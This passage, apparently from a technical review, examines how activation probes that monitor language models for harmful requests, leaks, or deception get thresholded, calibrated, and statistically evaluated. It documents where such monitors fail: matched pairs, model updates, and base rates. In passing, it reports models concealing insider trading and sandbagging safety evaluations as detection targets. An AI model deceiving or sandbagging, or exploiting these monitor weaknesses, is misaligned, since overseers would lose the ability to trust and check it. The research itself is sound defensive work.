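Gao calculates that this takes 29 negatives for a 10% false-positive rate and 59 for 5%. The same formula gives 299 for 1%. If an operator has 70 pairs and sets the threshold at the highest negative score, there is still a 49% chance that the true false-positive rate is above 1%.

The operator must also decide whether the false-alarm rate applies to each step or to the whole task. If a monitor scores ten steps per task with a 5% false-alarm rate at each step, and the steps are independent, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports this problem with probes meant to detect when an agent is about to leak information. With thresholds at which about 5% of control calls raised an alarm, a sizeable share of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak had at least one alarm. With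 a stricter threshold, at which about 5% of control episodes raised an alarm, the probes caught only about a third of leaking episodes before the first leak.

The choice of negatives also matters a great deal. Suppose ordinary traffic in the Gaussian example consists of harmless messages on topics whose offsets average 9 points lower than those in the contrast pairs, with the same spread. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on this traffic is −2.9. It catches 90% of the positives in the pairs, and the AUROC of those positives against ordinary traffic is 0.995. The detector would look excellent in an evaluation that used only ordinary traffic, even though the same threshold flags 74% of the negatives in the pairs.

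### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz found this pattern in real models. His July 2026 experiment, the source of the pairwise accuracies and AUROCs in the previous section, also applied a threshold chosen on broad data to matched pairs.

He used five language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each one, he computed a difference-in-means direction from 100 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, and 100 harmless requests in Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. He used another 100 of each to choose the layer and the threshold. He set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the harmful requests' scores, so it should catch about 95% of similar harmful requests.

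He then checked the directions on another 320 AdvBench requests and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals. By the usual standards, they were very good detectors. The AUROC was at least 0.996 for every model, and the thresholds caught 94.4–97.8% of the harmful requests while blocking at most 1.2% of the harmless ones.

The main test used 70 pairs of requests. A language model drafted them, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand. In each pair, both requests are about the same topic and have a similar form, but one asks for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work, such as analyzing a malicious program during an authorized investigation. Schwarz kept each direction, layer and threshold exactly as before:

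| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairwise accuracy | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.329 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 0.886 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.329 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.929 | 0.943 | 0.814 | 0.229 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 0.929 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.286 |
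| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 0.943 | 0.686 | 0.229 |

With Llama, all 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones scored above the threshold. The direction ordered 58 pairs correctly, but the threshold separated only one of them. With Mistral 7B, 98.6% of both the harmful and the harmless requests scored above the threshold, so blocking 98.6% of requests at random would have worked as well. The harmless requests in the pairs scored far higher than those in XSTest. A threshold low enough to catch 95% of AdvBench was therefore below the scores of nearly all the requests in the pairs.

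Part of this failure comes from the choice of threshold, which an operator could correct. To estimate how much, Schwarz kept the direction fixed and refitted the threshold on the pairs. He chose the threshold with the lowest average of the two error rates on four-fifths of the pairs, measured the errors on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until he had tested every pair. The last column of the table shows the resulting average error rate, where guessing would give 0.5. A rate of 0.329 means that, of the 70 pairs, the thresholds split 24 more the right way than the wrong way, and a rate of 0.229 means 38 more.

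The overlap between the two classes accounts for most of the remaining error. In the Gaussian model, the AUROC determines the lowest average error any threshold can achieve. The five AUROCs in the table imply minimum errors between 0.22 and 0.36, and each measured error is within 0.04 of its prediction. A better method of choosing thresholds therefore probably wouldn't help much for these directions.

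Three other sets of matched pairs, 380 pairs in total, gave similar results. The unchanged thresholds caught 83.7–100% of harmful requests and blocked 46.5–100% of harmless ones. Schwarz also set criteria in advance for what he calls the "Entanglement Wall". They include a large loss of AUROC and an error above 0.20 after refitting, both with statistical confidence. Three of the five directions met all the criteria on the main set, while the evidence for the two Qwen models was mixed.

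### Better directions for the same pairs

Schwarz's other tests limit what one can conclude from these failures. He first replaced the difference in means with logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same broad data and with thresholds set by the same percentile rule. These had the opposite problem, blocking only 0–21.4% of the matched harmless requests but catching just 20.0–67.1% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression ordered pairs best, with pairwise accuracies of 0.943–0.971, but at its transferred thresholds it still missed between a third and 57% of harmful requests.

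He also trained classifiers only on counts of words or short strings of characters, without activations. On the broad data they had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987. On the matched pairs these fell to 0.535 and 0.567, and the transferred thresholds blocked 65.7% and 80.0% of harmless requests. Classifiers that don't use activations can therefore transfer poorly too. AdvBench and the harmless sets differ so much in vocabulary that a classifier can tell them apart by vocabulary alone, so the 0.99 figures on broad data are weak evidence of detecting harm. The activation directions did retain more of their performance on the matched pairs than the word counts did.

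Training on matched pairs largely removed the problem. For the three smaller models, classifiers trained on some pairs and tested on others had AUROCs of 0.980–0.995 and average errors of 0.036–0.114. When Schwarz applied them to two of the other sets of pairs, the AUROCs were still 0.930–0.982. The activations evidently contain information that separates the two kinds of request, even though the original directions do not isolate it. But a classifier trained on word counts from the matched pairs also reached an AUROC of about 0.955, and adding activations gave no measurable improvement. The classifiers may therefore have partly learned habits of wording in the generated requests.

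The strongest counter-evidence comes from directions that never used matched pairs for training. Schwarz fitted whitened mean-difference directions on 3,008 other requests in 43 categories. Whitening rescales the activations so that coordinates which vary widely within a class count for less. This should shrink the pair offset, because topic causes much of that variation. The results fit this explanation:

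| Measure on the 70 pairs | Original directions, five models | Whitened directions, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.829–0.929 | 1.000 |
| AUROC | 0.701–0.860 | 0.945–0.974 |
| Error after refitting | 0.229–0.329 | 0.071–0.093 |
| Harmful requests caught, transferred threshold | 0.943–1.000 | 0.943–0.971 |
| Harmless requests blocked, transferred threshold | 0.686–0.986 | 0.157–0.257 |

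Whitening may not account for all of the improvement, since Schwarz also changed the training data, the prompt format and how he combined tokens. He picked these directions for the threshold test after seeing that they ranked the pairs well, which could inflate the results. The whitened thresholds still blocked a larger share of harmless requests in the matched pairs (11 to 18 of 70) than in the broad data used to set them (1 of 479). On the other three sets, they blocked a smaller share of harmless requests than in the matched pairs (5.1–14.0%) but also caught a smaller share of harmful ones (80.6–90.7%).

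The experiment has other limits. Schwarz, the sole author, labelled every request without a second human reviewer, and the paper is a preprint. An automated judge agreed with 94.2% of his labels for single requests, but found that the two requests had the same form in only 72.1% of pairs. The pairs are synthetic, and Qwen 2.5 32B, which drafted the main set, is also one of the models tested. The Llama and the smaller Qwen are community versions whose publishers had altered their refusal behaviour, although the unaltered Mistral models failed in the same way. The set is deliberately full of difficult cases, so blocking 98.6% of its harmless requests does not mean that a monitor would block 98.6% of legitimate security questions in practice, or of all messages.

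### A threshold set on unrelated chat

The deception probes of 2025 look much more successful, partly because they were tested against different negatives. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on one of two simple datasets: contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, or responses to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The probes distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the dataset.

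The probe detected 95–99% of the deceptive responses when the threshold was set so that 1% of unrelated chat responses exceeded it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call such probes promising but do not yet consider them good enough to serve as a robust defence.

The AUROCs and the detection rates use different negatives. The AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones in the evaluation data, while the detection rate depends on a threshold set on unrelated chat. Under the Gaussian formula, an AUROC of 0.96 would give only 56% detection at a 1% false-positive rate on the same honest responses. The actual detection rate was at least 95%, which suggests that the probe separates deception more easily from unrelated chat than from honest answers in similar situations. Scores that aren't normally distributed could also explain some of the difference.

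Unrelated chat is still a sensible choice for estimating how often a deployed monitor would flag ordinary messages. Most messages it processes have nothing to do with deception, and a monitor that flags many of them is useless. The 1% figure means that this probe would leave 99% of such messages unflagged, if real traffic resembles the chat data. Collecting more of this data doesn't require deciding which responses are deceptive.

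The 1% figure doesn't measure how often the probe flags honest responses that involve deception, such as a model's truthful account of a trade it had reason to hide. A probe that responded partly to the subject of deception could pass the chat test and still flag many of these. The Gaussian formula gives a rough idea of the possible range. A threshold that catches 95% of deceptive responses would flag about 20% of the honest responses in a dataset with an AUROC of 0.96, but only 0.3% in one with an AUROC of 0.999. A researcher could measure the actual rate by applying the threshold from unrelated chat to the honest responses in each dataset and counting the false positives.

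Schwarz's results show how large the difference can be. For Llama, the same threshold blocked none of the 250 XSTest prompts but 69 of the 70 matched requests. XSTest is supposed to be hard because its safe prompts can provoke refusals, yet testing on it did not reveal this problem. The two experiments differ in their models, concepts and methods, so his figures do not predict how the deception probes would do on matched negatives. The probes' AUROCs of 0.96 and above against honest responses suggest that they would do considerably better.

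### When a threshold stops working

A threshold can also be wrong for later traffic. In the AgentDojo test, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set a threshold that should have kept false alarms below 10%, with 95% confidence. On new cases the false-alarm rate was 18.7% (14 of 75). If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the old ones, the probability of a result this bad would have been about 0.002. More likely, the test tasks differed from the earlier ones, and a larger sample of the earlier tasks would not have fixed that.

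A probe's scores on the same messages can change when operators replace the underlying language model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probes or thresholds. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. None of the AUROCs changed by more than 0.0058.

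In the Gaussian example with τ = 3, an update that adds 3 points to all scores raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 9% without changing AUROC or pairwise accuracy. An update can also lower scores. When Shire and Kim moved from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

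Most of the large changes came from one group of tests, which mainly replaced a base model with its instruction-tuned version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of that group's nine comparisons. In the other group, which mostly compared successive instruction-tuned versions, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

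The repair is fairly simple if the operator has kept the benign prompts that set the original threshold. Shire and Kim scored these prompts with the new model and recomputed the 1% threshold, which returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons of the first group. This needs no new labels, but it only controls false positives. The operator also has to score labelled harmful prompts with the new model to learn how many the new threshold catches.

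## Turning scores into probabilities

A threshold gives only a yes or a no. An operator who has to weigh missed attacks against false alarms also needs to know how likely a message with a given score is to be an attack. If a missed attack is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any message whose probability of being an attack exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. This works only if about 2% of the messages labelled "2%" are attacks.

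Probabilities are calibrated if, for every value of p, a share p of the inputs that receive probability p are positive. Calibration depends on the population of inputs, so the same probabilities can be calibrated on one set of messages and badly miscalibrated on another.

### Measuring calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher sorts test inputs into bins by predicted probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the share of positive inputs in each bin against the bin's average predicted probability. If the probabilities are calibrated, the points fall on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the predicted probabilities in that bin are too high.

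Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average distance between the two quantities, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (inputs in bin / all inputs) × |share positive − average stated probability|

Suppose a probe gives 100 inputs a probability of 0.9, and 70 of them are positive. It gives another 100 a probability of 0.1, and 30 of those are positive. Both bins are off by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.1 with 0.3 reduces it to zero. Giving every input a probability of 0.5 would also reduce the ECE to zero, because half of the inputs are positive, but the operator couldn't use those probabilities to distinguish positive inputs from negative ones.

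The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, so lower is better:

| Stated probabilities | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 for every input | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

The overconfident probabilities in the first row are no better by this measure than 0.5 for everything. The Brier score can be split to show why:

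Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty, 0.25 here, is the Brier score from predicting the overall share of positives for every input. Discrimination is how far below this the score would be after the best recalibration, and miscalibration is how much higher the actual score is than the recalibrated one. In the first row, both are 0.04, so they cancel out. The second row has the same discrimination and no miscalibration.

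### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Both methods leave the direction w unchanged and learn a map from its scores to probabilities. They need labelled inputs that the researcher did not use to find w, because w usually separates the training inputs better than it separates new ones.

Platt scaling is logistic regression with the score as its only input:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(as + b))

The researcher scores the calibration inputs, finds the values of a and b that make the inputs' actual labels most probable, and applies the formula with those values to new scores. The slope a sets how fast the probability rises with the score, and for a given slope, the intercept b sets the score at which the probability crosses 0.5. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that fits only the slope.

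Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular curve. It requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises, and finds the step function with the smallest squared error under that constraint. The ten scores of the five invented pairs from the first section show how it works. In order of score, their labels are:

| Score | −1.9 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 (two inputs) | 2.6 | 4.1 |
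|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share positive | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The algorithm starts from the middle row. Wherever a value is higher than the one to its right, the algorithm merges the two groups and replaces both values with their average, weighted by the number of inputs in each group. It repeats this until no value is higher than the next.

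The fitted map assigns a probability of 1 to every score of 4.1 or more, based on a single input. Isotonic regression can fit curves that Platt scaling cannot, but it needs more data to fit them reliably.

### What recalibration leaves unchanged

A map g is strictly increasing if g(a) > g(b) whenever a > b. Such a map preserves every comparison between two scores, including ties, so it cannot change pairwise accuracy or AUROC, which are both averages over these comparisons. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove this for AUROC and conclude that a preserved ranking cannot validate probabilities.

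Platt scaling with a positive slope is strictly increasing, so a researcher can use it to make a probe's probabilities much better or much worse without changing its pairwise accuracy. If we read the ten invented scores directly as log odds (a = 1, b = 0), the pairwise accuracy is still 0.70, but the Brier score is 0.32, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time.

Isotonic regression is an exception because its flat steps create ties. In the example, it raises AUROC from 0.58 to 0.68, though only on the data used to fit it. Pairwise accuracy stays at 0.70 only because the half credit lost on pair 2 happens to cancel the half credit gained on pair 5.

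### The missing intercept

A researcher who has only contrast pairs might try to fit the probabilities to the pairs themselves. Suppose the log odds that a single input is positive are as + b. Put the two members of a pair in random order and call their scores s₁ and s₂. Exactly one of them is positive, and the probability that it is the first is

e^(as₁ + b) / (e^(as₁ + b) + e^(as₂ + b)) = 1/(1 + e^−a(s₁ − s₂))

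A logistic model fitted to pair differences can identify the slope a but not the intercept b, which cancels in the subtraction. If each pair had its own intercept, those would also cancel, which is why statisticians use this model, known as conditional logistic regression, for matched data. It is the right tool for estimating an effect within pairs, but without b it can't give the probability that a single message is positive.

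Even the slope does not carry over to single inputs. In the Gaussian model with δ = 2, σ = 0.5 and τ = 3, the difference s₁ − s₂ has mean δ if the first member is positive and −δ if the second is, with variance 2σ² in both cases. The log odds that the first is positive are therefore

(δ/σ²)(s₁ − s₂) = 8(s₁ − s₂)

For a single input from the same set, the means are ±δ/2 and the variance is σ² + τ², so the log odds are

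(δ/(σ² + τ²)) s = 0.216 s

Using the slope of 8 for single inputs overstates the log odds 37-fold, even if the researcher somehow has the right intercept (zero in this example):

| Score of a single input | Correct probability | Probability with the slope from pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.527 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 0.554 | 0.9997 |
| 3 | 0.657 | more than 0.9999999 |

With the slope from pairs, the Brier score is about 0.36 and the ECE about 0.35. The correct slope gives a Brier score of 0.225, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5, because the scores of single inputs carry little information here.

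The factor of 37 is (σ² + τ²)/σ², which equals 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between partners' scores. A researcher can therefore estimate the overstatement from the pairs. With a correlation of 0.5, the log odds would be twice as large as they should be. The slope of 8 would be correct for a single message if the monitor could subtract the message's offset.

The remedy is to fit Platt scaling to single labelled inputs, ignoring how they are paired. A difference-in-means direction also needs this step, because the method produces a vector but no constant term.

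### One positive in a thousand

Fitting to single inputs from a contrast set still leaves a problem, because half of those inputs are positive by construction. At a threshold with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, 95 of every 96 flags on the contrast set are correct.

Now suppose that one message in a thousand is positive. A million messages contain 1,000 positives, of which the threshold flags 950. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 negatives, which is 9,990 messages. Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are correct. In general, if π is the share of positives, or base rate, the share of flags that are correct (the precision) is

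precision = π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR)

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) uses this formula to compare detectors of AI-generated images at a base rate of 1%. An ensemble of detectors would have a precision of 0.13 and a rival detector would have 0.57, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times the rival's. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision is 0.076 if 2% of runs are attacks, or 12 false alerts for each true one. Precision falls to 0.004 if 0.1% of runs are attacks.

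Probabilities from a balanced set need a matching correction. If the base rate changes from π to π′, Bayes' rule gives

new log odds = old log odds + ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π))

Lowering the base rate from one half to one in a thousand subtracts ln 999, or about 6.9, from the log-odds. A predicted probability of 0.99 then becomes 0.09, and a predicted probability of 0.999 becomes 0.5.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that this correction leaves an error in the log odds the same size, but the error in the probability may grow or shrink. Suppose the probe gives a probability of 99% on the balanced set when the true probability is 95%. After the correction, it gives 9.0% when the true probability is 1.9%, so an estimate that was slightly too high is now nearly five times the true value.

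The correction also assumes that the proportions of positives and negatives may change but the distribution of scores within each class does not. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this prior probability shift, and it is also known as label shift. Contrast pairs are unlikely to satisfy this assumption, since their negatives resemble positives much more than ordinary messages do. The corrected probabilities for high scores will be too low if ordinary negatives score lower than the matched ones, and too high if traffic is full of harmless messages on high-scoring topics. In the hijacking study, three of the detectors flagged hard negatives more often than benign runs, so the study's precision figures depend on the mix of negatives as well as on the base rate.

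Afrin and Shihab tested a version of the correction that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores. They had language models judge answers on eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarization, by stating the probability that each answer was correct. When they simulated a change in the base rate alone, the correction reduced the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and using the true rates reduced it to 0.173. When they moved between real tasks, the correction gave a worse Brier score than the uncorrected judge in 49% of cases.

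### Medical answers in four styles

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured the calibration of probes that detect wrong medical answers. They took 500 US medical exam questions from MedQA and paired each with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every question and answer in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical notes and casual internet language.

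For each of four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, a logistic regression probe was trained on the textbook versions of 400 questions. It was then tested on the other 100 questions in all four registers, with both answers to each. The average AUROC was 0.775 for textbook prose and 0.095 lower for the other registers. AUROC fell by only 0.03 on medical specialties absent from training. On questions from other collections, it fell by 0.12 for MMLU-medical and 0.21 for MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions.

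To study calibration, they used half of the held-out questions to fit Platt scaling and isotonic regression and the other half to measure ECE. These are averages over the four models:

| Register | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
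| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

The raw probabilities were poor even for the register used in training, probably because each probe had at least 2,304 coordinates and only 800 training examples, so it could separate the training classes perfectly. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues observed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that once a neural network classifies nearly all training examples correctly, training can still reduce its loss by making the predictions more extreme.

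Only one of the 16 combinations of model and register had an ECE below 0.05, which Mishra and colleagues give as the usual standard for good calibration. That standard is hard to meet with such a small sample, since each ECE comes from about 100 inputs in ten bins. Even if the probabilities were perfectly calibrated and spread evenly over those bins, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.1. The textbook figures after recalibration are therefore consistent with good calibration, but the raw figures are far too high to be noise.

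Recalibration seems to have partly worked when the register changed, but the design makes this hard to judge. Mishra and colleagues describe splitting the textbook questions and then running the same protocol across all registers, which could mean that they refitted the maps for each register or that they reused the textbook ones. Reuse would explain why isotonic regression worked well on textbook prose and badly elsewhere. A reused map would also have to handle large shifts in the best cutoff, which for Llama-3-8B was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patient wording and 0.04 on colloquial wording.

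They report no ECE for new specialties or new collections. On MedMCQA, the AUROCs were only 0.52 to 0.60, so recalibration could at best move nearly every probability close to 0.5. Those probabilities would accurately reflect the probe's weak discrimination, but they would not be useful.

On one held-out question, the probe gave a probability of 1.000 to the wrong answer and 0.003 to the correct one. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme, but the wrong answer still scores higher.

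### Separating calibration from discrimination

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, studied probes that predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They tested whether calibration could compensate for unsuitable training negatives. They trained one set of probes with unanswerable questions and their original passages as negatives, and another with the same questions but the passages deleted. They then fitted Platt scaling for both sets on the same labelled examples, all of which included passages.

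They tested logistic regression probes for two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on articles that they had not used before. The tests used 1,312 questions from SQuAD 2.0, half of them answerable, and 1,280 from RepLiQA, about 80% answerable:

| Test set and model | Negatives in training | AUROC | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Qwen | With passage | 0.947 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.167 |
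| SQuAD, Qwen | Passage deleted | 0.923 | 0.106 | 0.008 | 0.152 |
| SQuAD, Gemma | With passage | 0.934 | 0.099 | 0.005 | 0.156 |
| SQuAD, Gemma | Passage deleted | 0.904 | 0.121 | 0.007 | 0.136 |
| RepLiQA, Qwen | With passage | 0.996 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.147 |
| RepLiQA, Qwen | Passage deleted | 0.984 | 0.047 | 0.018 | 0.132 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma | With passage | 0.992 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.140 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma | Passage deleted | 0.978 | 0.064 | 0.024 | 0.123 |

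Miscalibration was small in every row of the table, so recalibration still worked on new articles from the same datasets. Most of the difference between the two kinds of training was in discrimination, which no increasing map can improve. For Qwen on SQuAD, the probe trained without passages had a Brier score 0.018 higher, and miscalibration accounted for only 0.002 of that. Both AUROC and miscalibration were higher on RepLiQA, so better ranking doesn't imply better calibration.

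An overall Brier score can hide errors in the rarer class. On RepLiQA, the better Qwen probe had a Brier score of 0.011 for answerable questions and 0.098 for unanswerable ones. A classifier that used only the number of words in the question and passage scored better on the unanswerable ones, at 0.050. Its overall score of 0.041 was close to the probes' scores. Good probabilities on a dataset are therefore weak evidence that a probe tracks the intended concept.

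In a smaller test with constructed scenarios, Zhang and colleagues compared passages containing the needed evidence with passages containing an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Probes trained on other scenarios ordered these passages almost perfectly within each scenario, with an AUROC of 1.000. At the training threshold, however, balanced accuracy was only 0.64 for Qwen and 0.59 for Gemma. Choosing a new threshold on half of the test scenarios and applying it to the other half raised balanced accuracy to 0.90 and 0.92. The direction did not change, so most of the failure came from the threshold, which comparisons within a scenario cannot determine.

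### Recalibrating for new inputs

Guo and colleagues assume that calibration and test data come from the same distribution. Evidence from other settings suggests that a calibration map often fails when they don't. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes predicting whether a model will answer correctly generalize reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests models on satellite images and finds that temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed the ECE under heavy cloud, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

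Afrin and Shihab compared reusing an old calibration map with fitting a new one. Across 448 moves between tasks, Platt scaling fitted on the old task gave a worse Brier score than the raw probabilities in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task did so in 9%. The judges were small models that stated their probabilities in words, and each old-task map was fitted on only 24 examples, so the rates may differ for probes.

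Sixteen labels would not be enough for a monitor for rare events. If one message in a thousand is positive, a random sample of 16 has a 98% chance of containing no positives, and an operator would have to label about 16,000 messages to expect 16 positives. Labelling more of the high-scoring messages would find positives faster. If the operator selects messages by score alone, the share of positives at any given score stays the same, so Platt scaling can use these labels as they are, provided its curve has the right shape.

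## Chance, selection and leakage in the reported figure

A pairwise accuracy of 90% may mean 18 correct pairs out of 20 or 900 out of 1,000. It may come from a direction the researcher fixed in advance or from the best-scoring of 40 layers, and the held-out pairs may be near-copies of the training pairs. Readers need these details to judge how close to 90% the accuracy would be on new pairs.

### An exact interval

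Suppose a direction orders a share p of all pairs of some kind correctly. If the n held-out pairs are independent draws from that kind and there are no ties, the number of correct pairs follows the binomial distribution:

P(k correct) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. The exact 95% interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, excludes the values of p that would make the result too surprising. At its lower limit, k or more correct pairs would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and at its upper limit, k or fewer would. For 20 correct pairs out of 20, the lower limit solves

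p^20 = 0.025

which gives p = 0.83. A perfect score on twenty pairs is therefore compatible with a direction that gets one pair in six wrong. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors fails here, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%. The exact limits for an accuracy of 90% are:

| Correct pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
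| 18 of 20 | 68–99% |
| 45 of 50 | 78–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82–95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88–92% |

With Schwarz's 70 pairs, the interval is about 72–91% for his lowest result (58 correct) and 84–98% for his highest (65 correct). The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the two directions differ. Because both were tested on the same pairs, a better comparison uses only the pairs that exactly one direction orders correctly.

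### Pairs that succeed or fail together

The binomial formula assumes independent pairs, but contrast pairs often come in related groups. A researcher might write ten sentence templates and fill each with ten topics to get 100 pairs. If a direction fails on one template because of its wording, it may fail on all ten pairs built from it.

In an extreme case, the direction orders every pair correctly in nine templates and every pair wrongly in the tenth. The accuracy is 90%, and the binomial interval for 90 out of 100 is 82–95%. But the experiment effectively has only ten trials, one per template, and the exact interval for nine out of ten is 55–99.7%.

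Real templates are seldom that uniform. A standard approximation for the effective number of independent pairs is the total number of pairs divided by 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the number of pairs per template and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two pairs from the same template. With g = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 100 pairs carry about as much information as 27 independent ones.

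Resampling whole groups avoids the need to estimate this correlation. The researcher draws ten templates at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and computes the accuracy on all their pairs, counting a template's pairs again each time it is drawn. The researcher repeats this a few thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. In the extreme case above, that range is 70–100%. This is wider than the binomial interval but still narrower than the exact interval for nine out of ten, because ten groups are too few for resampling to work well. If all 100 pairs are correct, resampling fails because every resample gives 100%. Counting each template as a single trial is then safer, and gives a lower limit of 69% for ten out of ten.

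The right group is the largest set of pairs that might succeed or fail for the same reason, such as pairs that share a template, a topic, or a single prompt from which a language model wrote them. When the statistic is AUROC, each pair is also a group, and Schwarz keeps its two members together when estimating uncertainty.

### Choosing the sign and the layer afterwards

A confidence interval covers the chance variation in accuracy for one fixed direction. If the researcher looks at the test pairs before choosing which direction to report, the reported accuracy tends to be too high, and the interval does not correct for this.

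A direction that orders pairs no better than a coin flip gets five out of ten pairs right on average. But if the researcher may reverse its sign after seeing the result, the count becomes the larger of the number right and the number wrong, which averages 6.23, or 62%. The average falls to 59% for twenty pairs and 54% for 100.

Choosing a layer gives luck more chances. A coin-flip direction with a free sign reaches 80% on twenty pairs if it gets at least 16 right or at least 16 wrong, which has a probability of 0.0118. If 40 layers behaved independently, the chance that at least one would reach 80% is

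1 − (1 − 0.0118)^40 ≈ 0.38

and the best layer would average about 76%. With 100 pairs, the chance of reaching 80% anywhere is less than one in ten million.

Layers are correlated because each one mostly passes on what it receives and adds something to it, so 40 neighbouring layers offer fewer than 40 independent chances of a high score. To account for this, a researcher can swap the labels within randomly chosen test pairs, using the same swaps at every layer, and record the accuracy of the best layer and sign. After many repetitions, the share of runs that match or beat the real result estimates how often selection alone would produce an accuracy that high. If pairs share a template, their labels should be swapped together. A simpler option is to choose the sign and layer on pairs outside the test set.

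Published work has done this in several ways. Contrast-Consistent Search finds a direction without labels, from pairs that answer a question with "yes" and "no". Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turn the score of each version into a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". They answer "yes" if

½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻) > ½

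which is the same as p⁺ > p⁻, so their accuracy is a pairwise accuracy. They first subtract the mean activation of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and likewise for "no", to remove the effect of the answer word itself.

The training objective used by Burns and colleagues cannot distinguish a direction that gets every question right from one that gets every question wrong. For simplicity, they report the higher of the two possible accuracies on each test set, although an appendix describes a way to fix the sign without labels. On a test set of 400 questions, the size of most of theirs, choosing the better sign raises a coin-flip predictor only to 52%, far below the method's average accuracy of 71.2%. But many untrained directions don't behave like coin flips, so the choice of sign may matter more than this comparison suggests.

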